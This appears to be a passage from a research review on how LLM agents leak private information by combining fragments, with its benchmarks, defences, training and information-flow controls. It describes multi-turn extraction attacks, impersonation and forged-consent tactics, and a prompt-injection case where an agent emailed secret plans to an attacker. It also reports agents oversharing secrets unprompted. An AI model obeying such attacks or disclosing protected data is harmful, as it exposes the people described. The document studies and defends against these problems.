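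The other two defences use votes. In self-voting, one agent votes several times on the same question and refuses if any vote is to block. In the collaborative scheme, the agents pool their records of the asker's questions and their own replies, but not their tables. Each then votes to answer, to block, or to give only a vague reply, and one vote to block is enough to refuse the question.

Every defence except plain reasoning requires someone to have listed the dangerous combinations beforehand. An agent that models intent therefore only has to detect that someone is collecting items its instructions already name, and doesn't have to discover dangers the owner overlooked.

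### What the defences blocked

The table gives the percentage of sensitive cases in which the attacker failed to learn the secret ("blocked") and of benign cases in which the asker got the right result ("benign").

| Defence | Qwen3-32B, blocked | Qwen3-32B, benign | Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked | Gemini 2.5 Pro, benign | GPT-5, blocked | GPT-5, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 | 68.9 | 34.1 | 65.9 | 70.5 | 63.6 |
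| List | 35.8 | 76.4 | 33.7 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.4 |
| List and history | 29.8 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 73.9 | 92.1 | 64.0 |
| Modelling intent | 88.8 | 57.1 | 96.6 | 52.9 | 94.2 | 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 61.0 | 81.1 | 65.6 |
| Collaborative voting | 86.5 | 70.2 | 89.9 | 69.7 | 88.0 | 66.3 |

With plain reasoning, Qwen3-32B agents blocked 31.1% of sensitive cases, so the attacker succeeded in the other 68.9%. The benign success rate was also 68.9%, which means the agents allowed sensitive and benign inferences equally often. Gemini agents did the same, at 65.9% for both.

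The agents may have refused almost nothing. A case counts as blocked whenever the attacker fails, even if the attacker misread a reply. Almost a third of the benign tasks also failed, although the agents had no good reason to refuse them, and the same ordinary mistakes could explain all of the 31.1% of attacks counted as blocked. GPT-5 did distinguish attacks from benign tasks, since the attacker learned 29.5% of the secrets while 63.6% of benign tasks succeeded.

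Adding the list and the history helped GPT-5 a great deal and the other two very little. One reason may be that the published prompt for this defence tells the agent to either answer a question or pass it to another agent. The prompt doesn't mention refusing, though GPT-5 apparently refused anyway.

Modelling intent raised blocking to between 89% and 97%. Benign success fell by 12 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 13 for Gemini, but only two for GPT-5. Patil and colleagues also checked, for Qwen3-32B and Gemini, whether the attacker obtained the right value at every step of its plan. Under this defence and the collaborative one, the attacker managed this far less often for sensitive targets, while benign plans mostly still worked. The high blocking rates therefore result from agents withholding answers, and not just from the attacker's confusion.

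In the Honolulu case, the agents that modelled intent refused to give payment methods, names or approvals. The collaborating agents gave the payment methods but refused to give names or approvals. Both groups kept Alice from identifying Jane Smith, but the collaborating agents did so with one fewer refusal.

### Does it help to consult the other agents?

Patil and colleagues conclude that the collaborative scheme offers the best balance, using two summary measures. The balanced outcome is the average of the two percentages in the table above. An agent scores 50 on it whether it answers everything perfectly or refuses everything. Overall success is stricter, because it counts a scenario only if the benign task succeeded and the attack on the same scenario failed.

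| Defence | Qwen3-32B, balanced | Qwen3-32B, overall | Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | Gemini 2.5 Pro, overall | GPT-5, balanced | GPT-5, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and history | 47.1 | 21.2 | 56.5 | 30.4 | 78.0 | 57.3 |
| Modelling intent | 73.0 | 49.0 | 74.7 | 50.6 | 77.9 | 59.3 |
| Self-voting | 77.3 | 57.4 | 76.9 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 52.2 |
| Collaborative voting | 78.4 | 52.9 | 79.8 | 61.8 | 77.2 | 57.8 |

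(The published balanced outcome for self-voting on Qwen3-32B is 78.7, but the two percentages behind it average 77.3.)

Only Gemini's results clearly support the conclusion. With Qwen3-32B, one agent voting with itself did about as well as collaboration on the first measure and better on the second. With GPT-5, using just a list and a history did slightly better than collaboration on the first measure, and modelling intent did better than collaboration on both measures.

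These gaps are all too small to trust. With 119 scenarios, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The percentages also don't all fit a total of 119. The three results for self-voting on Qwen3-32B can share a total only if it is 68. The collaborative scheme on the same model is reported to block 86.5% of attacks and complete 70.2% of benign tasks. If both rates covered the same scenarios, it would do both in at least 56.7% of them, but the reported overall success is 52.9%. Different runs seem to be missing from different results.

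Collaboration does seem to have one real advantage. It completed more benign tasks than modelling intent or self-voting on all three models. On Qwen3-32B the gap was about 13 points, and collaboration lost nothing there compared with plain reasoning. Depending on what information leaks, a bank might well accept a few more leaks in exchange for agents that still complete benign tasks.

It isn't clear why collaboration helps, because the scheme both adds voters and pools the agents' records. The older theory suggests that the records matter more, since the two agents that gave away Lisa's injuries both reasoned perfectly and lacked only a common log. A version with pooled records and a single judge would settle this, but Patil and colleagues didn't test one.

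The self-voting results are also hard to interpret. Patil and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and Gemini at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word. If they used this setting for the votes too, repeated votes should be almost identical, so the improvement came mostly from asking the model for a verdict rather than from asking several times.

The comparison omits a much simpler control. Qiao and colleagues describe the attack as joining key-value tables spread across the defenders. If each agent holds one table and the owner has listed the dangerous sets, ordinary software could record which tables a querier has used and refuse the table that would complete a dangerous set. This is the "any two tables but not the third" rule that would have suited the bank. It would stop any single account from carrying out an attack that needs the whole set. It would also block any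 benign task that needs the same tables. A model's judgement could be useful in those cases, but the study doesn't show how often they occur.

### How much history does an agent need?

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reflections and Fragments* that some memory of earlier questions is necessary. They study harmful requests to chatbots in general, but the argument also applies to the bank. Suppose a receptionist asks agent C which desk has the 10:30 on Tuesday, and somebody who already knows that Osei has the 10:30 asks the same question. If agent C sees only the current question, it can't tell the two apart. To be certain of never completing the secret, it has to refuse both, so it can't help the receptionist.

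Remembering a fixed number of recent questions, such as the last ten, doesn't solve this, because the asker can ask harmless questions about opening hours until the revealing one is forgotten. A running record works if it always distinguishes histories in which answering is safe from those in which it isn't. La Malfa and colleagues show that such a record may need exponentially many possible states. This rules out very short summaries but not logs, since a log with *n* yes-or-no entries already has 2ⁿ possible states.

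A second result is more worrying for an owner who has no list of dangerous combinations. If the owner can recognise one only by submitting candidates to a black box that classifies each as harmful or harmless, checking whether a question completes one can take exponentially many attempts. Lahjouji and Colaco consider composition the kind of disclosure that step-by-step controls address least.

### What the attacker didn't have to do

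All the questions in the 119 scenarios come from one known asker. The proofs by La Malfa and colleagues also cover fully coordinated attackers by treating them as a single attacker, but a real system would have to know which accounts to merge. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a service's record of requests can be identical whether or not separate accounts pool the answers elsewhere. Modelling intent and voting can't recover a fact that isn't in the record, so these defences need a reliable way to link identities.

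The defenders also don't know what the asker knew at the start. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a later study by three of the researchers behind the 119 scenarios, examines this problem. An attacker might know that Diana works in the operations division and want to find out her department and team. The defender has to work out what the attacker already knows, then steer it towards a false answer consistent with that knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro estimated the attacker's prior knowledge correctly less than half the time. In the hard scenarios it fooled 34% of attackers, and GPT-5.4 fooled 27%. Training raised the success rate of a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 13% to about eight points above Gemini's.

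This shows that models can learn to estimate what an asker knows, but Xiao and colleagues assume that every asker is hostile, which the bank can't do. A defender trained to mislead would need some other way to recognise the honest receptionist. Without one, it would send Osei to the wrong desk, as Biskup's lying censor might.

An attacker with a fixed plan also has no reason to invent new tactics. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) had language models alternately rewrite the instructions for attackers and defenders, using the results of simulated conversations. The attackers moved from direct requests to impersonating other people and forging consent. The defenders moved from simple rules to a fixed sequence of identity checks, similar to those banks use to verify callers.

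*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Unprotected agents preserved privacy in only 35.5% of cases. All the defences improved on this against ordinary attackers without making the agents less helpful, but all were brittle against attackers optimised to beat them. Attacks developed against one defence also worked on others. An attacker that adapts could therefore do better against some of the six defences than one that just follows a correct plan, so the results of Patil and colleagues aren't a worst case.

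### Repeating the test

*PrivAct* (2026) reuses the 119 scenarios to test a method that trains models to respect privacy. The attacker is again Qwen3-32B, but the defender is Llama 3.1 8B, an older model about a quarter of the size. With plain reasoning, Llama's overall success was 42.39%, roughly double the 21.7% Patil and colleagues found for Qwen3-32B. Nothing about the smaller model suggests it should do better, and the published results don't separate blocking from benign success. The scores probably depend a good deal on details of the set-up.

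Overall success was 42.39% before the privacy training and between 44.3% and 46.34% after it, but this may not be an improvement. If each percentage comes from a single run with at most 119 scored scenarios, 42.39% must be 39 successes out of 92, and the 45.35% from one of the trained versions must be 39 out of 86. That version would then have had the same number of successes as before training, and its percentage would be higher only because fewer scenarios were scored.

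*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests agents running on newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a secret in their prompts. Even when a model correctly refuses to reveal the secret, its harmless answers carry some information about it. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning used this information to extract complete social security numbers. The attack involves only one agent at a time, but it undermines the assumption in the 119 scenarios that an answer either contains a fragment or doesn't. An agent's wording can also depend on data it never mentions, which a log of disclosed fragments would miss.

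### Gradual questioning

*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) reports the most detailed audit of a single agent. In one scenario, the agent represents a hospital and answers an insurer's questions about a claim. It holds a patient's record with each item marked as appropriate or inappropriate to disclose. The attacker poses as the insurer and has up to 100 turns to extract a protected item. One version of the attacker plans several sub-goals and works through them, while the other reacts only to the latest reply. After each turn, a separate model checks whether the agent has revealed the protected item.

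In one exchange, the attacker asks about risk factors and learns nothing. The attacker then says that new guidelines sometimes require insurers to record hereditary markers, and asks if there are any. The agent reveals a fatal early heart attack on the mother's side of the family, which it was supposed to keep private.

Each test covered 20 people. The reactive attacker extracted the family medical history of 75% of them, and the planning attacker 65%. An earlier single-question attack, repeated 100 times, extracted it for 15%, and an earlier conversational attack for 55%. In a second scenario, where the agent schedules job interviews, both earlier attacks extracted nothing, but the new ones extracted 35% to 55% of the secrets. The agents had seemed safe there only because the tests were too weak. Honest askers finished within two to five turns in nearly every case, and the agents revealed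 no secrets by accident.

Larger attackers did better. With the planning strategy, a model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 55% of the time, one with 32 billion succeeded 65% of the time, and one with 70 billion succeeded 90% of the time. These models come from two different families, so size may not be the only cause. Still, Patil and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter attacker throughout, and a stronger one might get past their defences more often.

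The agent's memory may have contributed. It kept only the five latest exchanges word for word and replaced older ones with a summary. The summary had to leave out anything inappropriate to disclose, so it could easily omit what the agent had already revealed, which the agent would need to remember.

Das and colleagues report that the chance of a leak per turn peaks after 10 to 20 turns. In the scheduling scenario where they show this, it holds only for the planning attacker, which spends the early turns preparing. For the reactive attacker, the chance is highest at the start. Longer conversations can also leak more in total when nobody is attacking. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, found up to three times as much leakage between two cooperating agents after six turns as after one. A bank could transfer a conversation to a human after ten turns, since honest callers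 rarely need that many. This would hinder a planning attacker, but not a reactive one or anyone who can start a new conversation.

The attacker could sometimes infer protected information that the agent never stated. In one case the agent mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred depression. When the attacker guessed only if at least 90% of its repeated predictions agreed, it identified the mental health condition of 70% of patients. But it also guessed a condition for every patient who had none, usually because a general conversation about anxiety or depression had misled it.

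An outsider may be able to assemble a secret without questioning any agent. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that read a company's private documents and then search the web for related information. Each search looks harmless, but someone who can see all of them may be able to reconstruct facts from the documents. The agent receives no suspicious question, so the six defences would have nothing to block.

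## Do agents combine fragments when nobody is attacking?

Unlike the attackers in the 119 scenarios, the assistant that revealed an employee's possible job hunt to a manager in an expense report had no target or plan. Qiao and colleagues describe this example in a study they first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They tested how often six models make this kind of disclosure when a task gives them the opportunity.

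### Building cases from the secret

As in the expense report, every case has a sensitive conclusion that no single tool result supports but two or more support together. Results support a conclusion if they make it highly likely, even if they don't logically prove it. A language model judges whether they do, and a further check follows.

Qiao and colleagues built each case backwards from a sensitive conclusion, which they based on a collection of 65 laws, regulations and policies. They split the conclusion into two to five fragments and put each one in a different tool's result, alongside information that an ordinary task would need. They then wrote a user request that required the agent to read all of these results but not to state the conclusion. Each case also includes enough irrelevant tools to bring the total to six. There are 1,000 cases, 250 for each number of fragments.

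The simplest defence is to give an agent only the tools its task requires, but that can't work in this design because those are the tools that return the fragments.

The model is first given the request and a description of each tool, and chooses which tools to use. It then receives their stored results and writes its answer. A second model judges whether the answer completes the task and whether it states or clearly implies the secret, and a third model reviews these judgements.

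In one case, the user wanted to know whether an anonymised record matched an identity check for a background review. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B chose the same two tools, received the same results and completed the task. GPT-5.4 replied only that they matched. Qwen3-32B also explained that a coded marker in the record referred to custody and a court outcome, which revealed that the person had been in trouble with the law.

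### What the 88.6% means

On average, the six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the secret in 88.6% of them. Leak rates ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Qiao and colleagues combine the two rates into one score, the harmonic mean of the completion rate *C* and the share of cases without a leak, 1 − *L*:

H = 2 × *C* × (1 − *L*) / (*C* + 1 − *L*)

With *C* at 98.0% and 1 − *L* at 11.4%, H is 20.4 out of 100. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so an agent that constantly leaks or constantly refuses scores low even if it does well on the other measure. The ordinary average that Patil and colleagues used would give the same models 54.7.

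Secrets split into more fragments leaked more often, at a rate of 78.7% with two fragments and 93.4% with five. An outside attacker would find five fragments harder to collect than two, but an agent whose task requires all five already has them. This explains why the extra fragments gave no protection, but not why leakage rose.

The rate hardly changed when Qiao and colleagues removed the irrelevant tools or let two of the models call tools one at a time (85.5% each way). It was still 82.3% in the third of cases whose wording overlapped least with the secret, so the models weren't just copying suggestive phrases.

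Every test case contains a secret, and every task requires the results that reveal it. The 88.6% therefore estimates how often a model states such a conclusion once it has all the pieces, not how often agents leak in practice. Nobody knows how often real tasks provide all the pieces. If one office task in a thousand did, the overall leak rate would be below 0.1%.

The definition of a leak is also broad. The automatic judge is given only the secret and the answer, so an answer that tells users something about themselves counts the same as one that tells their manager. In the case that Qiao and colleagues publish in full, the secret is that somebody "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace", which few people would worry about. But such cases don't explain the high average, because the rate for health secrets was 90.2%. People who checked a sample of 300 cases agreed with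 the automatic judgements on completion and leakage about 90% of the time.

A better estimate would need tests that resemble real work more closely. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy, and they consider such a benchmark the tool the field most lacks.

### What agents tell each other

A system with several agents has more places where data can leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. In a typical scenario, the system has 29 sensitive fields, such as a diagnosis or a salary, and the task needs only three of them. They ran each scenario with a single agent and again with a coordinating agent that delegates to a worker. They counted a run as leaking if any field the task didn't need appeared in the place they were checking.

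The table shows the results for the pairs of agents. All five models date from 2024.

| Model | Leaks in final answers | Leaks in messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |
| All | 27.2% | 68.8% |

In 41.7% of runs, the final answer leaked nothing but the agents had passed on unnecessary data while producing it, so checking only the answers would have missed these leaks. Overall, the final answers leaked less often than those of a single agent, which leaked in 43.2% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the coordinating agent got more structured instructions.

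The agents overshared even without an attacker. In the half of the scenarios that had none, the rates were almost the same, at 26.6% for answers and 69.3% for messages. How much agents overshare seems to depend heavily on the set-up. In separate tests of four popular frameworks for building agents, also without attackers, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in their main test, but the 69.3% figure already excludes the scenarios with attacks.

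El Yagoubi and colleagues treat these messages as violations of data minimisation, the principle that each party should get only the data it needs. The messages stayed inside the system, so they are not breaches in the usual sense. El Yagoubi and colleagues also counted single fields, not conclusions drawn from several. But each unnecessary field gives the receiving agent a fragment, and that agent may already hold the others. If the bank's agent B needs a desk for 10:30 and sends agent C the whole booking, including Ruth Osei's name, agent C can link her to debt counselling without being asked.

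The usual defences did little to reduce internal leaks. On a smaller set of scenarios without attackers, an instruction to respect privacy reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final answer reduced leaks there from 48% to 1% but had no effect on messages. When El Yagoubi and colleagues also filtered the messages and shared memory, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the data that the filter removed. A ban on sharing any sensitive data reduced task success to between 35% and 65%. A filter that blocked less would need rules for which data each agent is entitled to combine.

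### What the tool logs reveal

Agents also send data to outside tools when they call them. In a sample of 100 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that the five models passed unnecessary sensitive data to these tools in 62% to 86% of runs. The companies that run the tools can log every call, and the logged calls together can reveal information even if each one was necessary.

In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (October 2026), Duan, Liu and colleagues measured how much personal information can be inferred from an agent's tool calls. They invented 1,000 people whose characteristics matched world population statistics, and gave each person four tasks, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. An agent carried out the tasks with real tools on 25 servers, making 67,950 calls. Another model then read the call logs, without the conversations, and guessed 17 attributes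 of each person, such as citizenship and religion.

| What the guesser sees | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 17.97% |
| Calls to one server | 24.24% |
| Log of one task | 26.25% |
| Logs of all four tasks, linked | 32.77% |

Somebody who sees an agent's calls to different servers can combine fragments without ever asking a question. One server might see only that a user wants journeys without stairs, and another only that the user never travels on Saturdays. A company that runs the gateway for all the calls sees both, as would server owners who pooled their logs.

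Most of the information came from the agent's requests rather than the tools' responses. The guesser was right 27.71% of the time when given the names and order of the calls plus the agent's requests, slightly more often than with the complete log. It was right 14.53% of the time with only the names and order, less often than with no log. An owner who wants to limit this leakage should therefore start with the wording of requests.

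The gains are modest. Even with all four logs, two thirds of the guesses were wrong. The guesser almost never recovered exact identifiers. From the logs of single tasks, it got 34 names and one phone number right in 16,000 attempts. Guessing may also be easier in this test than in real life, because the model that planned the tasks was given each person's full profile. However, reading a log cost about one cent with the cheapest of the four models tested, and someone who collects logs for years would have far more than four tasks.

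### When the task needs the secret

In the tests so far, a careful agent could finish its work without revealing anything. Negotiations are harder, because people often have to reveal something to reach a deal. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiations, each with three to seven agents. Each agent represents a person or organisation with private information that affects which deals they can accept.

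In one negotiation, the parties have to agree on a plan to connect renewable energy to the grid. A city commissioner knows that a new data centre will raise demand by 15%, but a confidentiality agreement forbids him to reveal this. His agent, running on GPT-5, didn't mention the data centre, but it told the head of the power company that there were "urgent pressures" and a big new project coming. Juneja and colleagues count a hint like this as a partial leak and an outright statement as a full one.

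They ran the negotiations with and without an explicit list of what each agent had to keep private. The figures are shares of all private items, as judged by GPT-5 from the transcripts.

| Model | Leaked without the list | Leaked with the list | Of which full leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
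| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

(The abstract gives GPT-5's 35.1% as the rate with explicit instructions, but the detailed results put that at 25.0%.)

Most of the leaks were hints. A single hint may be harmless, but the commissioner's agent will speak to several other agents over up to ten rounds, and they can share what they learned with each other.

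Juneja and colleagues found that agents which leaked more tended to satisfy more of the conditions for a good deal, which they interpret as a trade-off between privacy and success. The trade-off can't be strict, though, because GPT-5 leaked least and generally satisfied the most conditions. Leaking also rarely led to an agreement. GPT-4, which leaked most, got every party to accept the same proposal in only 13.5% of negotiations without the list, and Claude and Llama never did.

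It is hard to say how much of this leakage was wrong. *PiSAs* (2026), a later benchmark for agents that serve several users, notes that MAGPIE penalises the disclosure of each private item regardless of who receives it. Telling a regulator about the data centre therefore incurs the same penalty as telling a competitor. Juneja and colleagues also designed every negotiation to be solvable if the private facts are known, so an agent that withholds them all may be unable to do its job. A human negotiator would reveal some facts to some people, but the score doesn't measure how well an agent makes those choices.

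### Why do helpful models do this?

The leaks don't seem to come from a lack of ability. The models in the tool test completed nearly every task, and a version of Qwen3 with seven times as many parameters leaked almost as often as the smaller one (87.6% against 88.7%). GPT-4o leaked less than half as often as GPT-4o-mini in its answers to users, but slightly more often in its messages to other agents.

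Qiao and colleagues suggest that agents combine fragments because training rewards complete answers, and these results fit that explanation. A report that explains what a marker means looks more thorough than one that only confirms a match, so raters probably prefer it. But no experiment has compared models trained with and without that reward.

A simpler possibility is that the model never checks whether the conclusion belongs in the answer. The instructions in the tool test asked for a helpful assistant and didn't mention privacy. In AgentLeak, a privacy instruction made agents reveal less to users but hardly changed what they sent each other, as if other agents were entitled to the information.

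If the problem is that models answer without reasoning first, reasoning should help. Qiao and colleagues tested this by turning on reasoning mode in four models, so that each wrote out its reasoning before answering. They also tried three instructions: to report only what the task needs, to report only what suits the recipient and purpose, and to follow privacy law and policy.

| Instruction | Leaked, reasoning off | Leaked, reasoning on | H, reasoning off | H, reasoning on |
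|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.4% | 19.1 | 31.2 |
| Only what the task needs | 87.1% | 69.8% | 22.7 | 45.7 |
| Only what suits the recipient | 88.0% | 71.4% | 21.4 | 43.9 |
| Follow law and policy | 86.7% | 73.3% | 23.4 | 41.9 |

The instructions raised the combined score by an average of 12.6 points with reasoning, compared with only 3.4 without it. This suggests that a model can follow a rule such as "only what the task needs" much better if it can reason about what the task needs. But even the best combination leaked in almost 70% of cases, so failing to think about privacy can't be the whole explanation for the leaks.

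An agent's written reasoning can also leak the secret. Without a privacy instruction, the secret appeared in the reasoning in 82.4% of runs. It appeared only in the reasoning in 11% of runs and only in the answer in another 10%. In 92.4% of runs, it appeared in at least one of the two. According to Qiao and colleagues, Tommaso Green and others found in 2025 that longer reasoning can increase leakage within the reasoning. The same year, Dylan Sam and others found that reasoning didn't reliably help models tell authorised requests for confidential information from unauthorised ones.

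Whether reasoning helps therefore depends on who can read it. Reasoning helps a little if the bank deletes it and gives the user only the answer, and it helps rather more with a good instruction. If the reasoning goes into a log that staff can open, most of the benefit disappears.

### Training a model to leave things out

Qiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to reveal less private information. They first trained it on 1,500 answers that completed a task without revealing the secret, then on 1,800 pairs of one good and one bad answer. Each bad answer revealed the secret, included unnecessary private details, or refused a task that the model could have done safely. Treating these refusals as bad answers matters because a model trained only to avoid leaks could learn to do nothing.

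They tested the result on 500 new cases with reasoning off. Leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, while completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%. The combined score rose by 16.2 points, from 35.5 to 51.7, compared with an average gain of 5.0 from instructions on the same cases. (The starting score is higher than in the main test because these cases are easier.)

So training can prevent some of the leakage without making the model much less useful. But the trained model still leaked in nearly two thirds of cases, and the new cases were built the same way as the training data. Nobody has tested whether the training also helps other models or adds to the gains from reasoning and instructions.

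### Does leakage grow along a chain?

Training one agent may not be enough if several work in sequence and each adds a little leakage. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives a limit on the total. Agent *i* receives the previous agent's message, combines it with its own secret *S*ᵢ and some task data, and passes on a message *O*ᵢ. Suppose that the mutual information I(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ), the amount the message reveals about the agent's own secret, is at most εᵢ for each agent. (The study calls εᵢ a privacy budget, but it isn't the ε of differential privacy.)

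The analysis makes two assumptions. The agents' secrets are statistically independent, so knowing one says nothing about another. And the chain is Markov, meaning that an earlier secret can affect later messages only through the message the next agent receives. For *N* agents, the final answer then satisfies:

I(*O*_N; *S*₁, …, *S*_N) ≤ 2^(*N*−1) ε₁ + 2^(*N*−2) ε₂ + … + ε_N

If every agent has the same ε, the total is at most (2^*N* − 1)ε, or 7ε for three agents and 31ε for five. The bound grows this quickly because a message can reveal more about an agent's secret to someone who already knows the earlier secrets. The proof allows this extra amount to be as large as everything revealed so far, so the running total can double at each step.

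The bound is valid but far too pessimistic. A better one follows from the same assumptions if we start with the last agent. What the final answer reveals splits into two parts:

I(*O*_N; *S*₁, …, *S*_N) = I(*O*_N; *S*_N) + I(*O*_N; *S*₁, …, *S*_(N−1) | *S*_N)

The first part is at most ε_N. The second is what the answer reveals about the earlier secrets to somebody who knows the last one. It can't exceed what the previous message revealed about them, because the last agent has no other source. Repeating this argument back to the first agent gives a total of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N. Five agents can therefore leak at most 5ε, not 31ε. The losses add, as in basic composition, and there is no reason to expect early agents to matter more.

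The Markov assumption is a bigger problem for the bank. Suppose agent A replaces Osei's name with a random reference number, so that its message reveals nothing about who she is. If the last agent in the chain also has the list matching reference numbers to names, it can put her name back into the answer without revealing any secret of its own. The Markov assumption excludes this case because the list is a second route from the name to the answer. Agents that share customer numbers, files or a memory routinely have such routes.

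The training method in the same study rewards correct answers and penalizes leakage. A small extra network learns to distinguish real pairs of a message and a secret from randomly shuffled pairs. The better it does this, the more the message must reveal about the secret, so its success provides an estimate of the mutual information between them. The agents are trained to keep that estimate low while the extra network is trained to improve it.

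On medical exam questions, the penalty reduced average estimated leakage per agent from 1.05 to 0.14 in chains of five agents based on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The share of secrets that an adversary failed to infer rose from 21% to 70%, and the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 87% to 81%. Results for chains of two to four agents, and for other models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, were similar.

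Without the penalty, the average also rose with the length of the chain, from 0.49 for two agents to 1.05 for five. The study presents this as confirmation of the doubling bound, but that bound limits what the final answer reveals about all the secrets when each agent's own leakage stays fixed, and here each agent's own leakage went up. The longer chains also contained different agents, including two whose job was to remove sensitive material, which evidently didn't help much.

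The secrets in the medical test were internal data, such as an agent's private prompt, rather than patients' diagnoses. A further test used realistic privacy scenarios, where the secrets included whom the data described and who was meant to receive it. With two agents based on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, training reduced the adversary's success from 61% to 25% and the share of helpful actions from 90% to 86%. With four agents, the adversary still succeeded 34% of the time after training. The method also requires access to a model's internal parameters, so a bank that rents its models from a provider usually couldn't use it.

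## Can tracking where data came from control what agents combine?

Training makes a model less likely to reveal a combination, but it can't guarantee that the model won't. The software that runs the agents has more control, because it carries out every tool call and can block messages. To block the right ones, it has to track which data went into each message.

### Permission checks judge one access at a time

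Organisations usually control access in one of three ways. Role-based systems give permissions to a job, such as receptionist. Attribute-based systems check facts about the person, the data and the circumstances, such as a department or the time of day. Relationship-based systems, modelled on Google's Zanzibar, follow links between people and data, such as "adviser to this customer". Tallam argues that all three are inadequate for agents because they don't limit what data somebody may combine from several permitted accesses.

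Suppose the bank wants a reception assistant to use any two of three tables for a task, but never all three. A check based only on the assistant, the table and the time must allow access to each table, because some tasks need it, so the assistant can open all three. The bank could enforce the rule by adding "tables already opened" to the attributes, but this works only because the check then uses a history of what the assistant has opened.

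Tallam gives a longer example from due diligence, the investigation of a company before a deal. An analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change the company's valuation. A coordinating agent splits the request into searches for financial records, legal annexes and a review committee's memo. The retrieval agent is allowed to access the deal room but not the committee's restricted workspace, where the memo is. Another agent writes the summary.

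An ordinary permission check can keep the retrieval agent from reading the memo. But it can't determine whether an agent allowed to read both the financial records and the legal annexes may also combine them. Nor can it ensure that the analyst learns the summary is incomplete, and telling the analyst may reveal that a restricted memo exists. Tallam concludes that a system must be able to specify which combinations each person may receive, and enforce this before it returns an answer.

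### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along as agents use the data, and checks it before anything leaves the system. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built this into FIDES, a planner that decides at each step whether an agent should query the model, call a tool or finish.

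A label can simply list who may read the data. Suppose the bank chooses these:

| Table | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| A: names and customer numbers | Reception, call centre, advisers |
| B: customer numbers and appointment times | Reception, call centre, advisers |
| C: appointment times and desks | Reception, branch planning, advisers |

When an agent combines data, an operation called a join gives the result a label that lists only the people who may read every input. Suppose the call centre asks an assistant what Ruth Osei should bring on Tuesday. The assistant looks up her number in A and her appointment in B, and the label still lists reception, the call centre and advisers. It then looks up the desk in C, which removes the call centre from the list. When the assistant tries to reply, the software checks the recipient against the label and blocks the message.

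The check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It also works when several agents cooperate, as long as the labels stay attached to their messages. *AgentLeak* found agents passing whole records to each other. If those records were labelled, the receiving agent would at least inherit their restrictions.

### Low plus low is still low

If a receptionist asks the same question, the software lets the assistant reply that Osei is coming for debt counselling. Reception may read all three tables, so it is still on the list after every join.

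This would happen with any reader lists. Anyone on every input's list is also on the result's list, so the bank can keep the combination from reception only by removing reception's access to one of the tables. The simpler labels "low" and "high" have the same problem. A result gets the join of its inputs' labels, which is the lowest label at least as high as both, so two low items give a low result. Ordinary labels therefore stop restricted data from reaching the wrong person, but they don't restrict a combination that is sensitive when its parts are unrestricted.

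The bank can close the gap by labelling data with its source. The assistant's reply would then carry the label {A, B, C}, and the bank could write a rule that allows only advisers and the customer to receive anything that depends on all three. The tracking stays the same, but the labels now distinguish the sources and somebody has written a rule for this specific combination.

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PCAS that can enforce such rules. It records every message, tool call and result in a dependency graph, with arrows from each event to the later events it informed. An ordinary log lists the same events chronologically but doesn't show which of them contributed to a given action. Before an agent acts, a monitor follows the arrows backwards, through other agents if necessary, to find everything the action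 depends on. If a rule forbids the action, the monitor blocks it and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else.

One of their rules already depends on a combination of data. It blocks email to outsiders only if the agent has used both a file from an untrusted source and sensitive internal data. The rule is meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. In five trials without the monitor, the agent obeyed such instructions every time and emailed secret merger plans to an attacker, despite instructions in its prompt not to. With the rule in force, the agent never managed to send them. The bank could use the same kind of rule for its three tables, although nobody has tested such a rule on harmless facts that together reveal a sensitive one.

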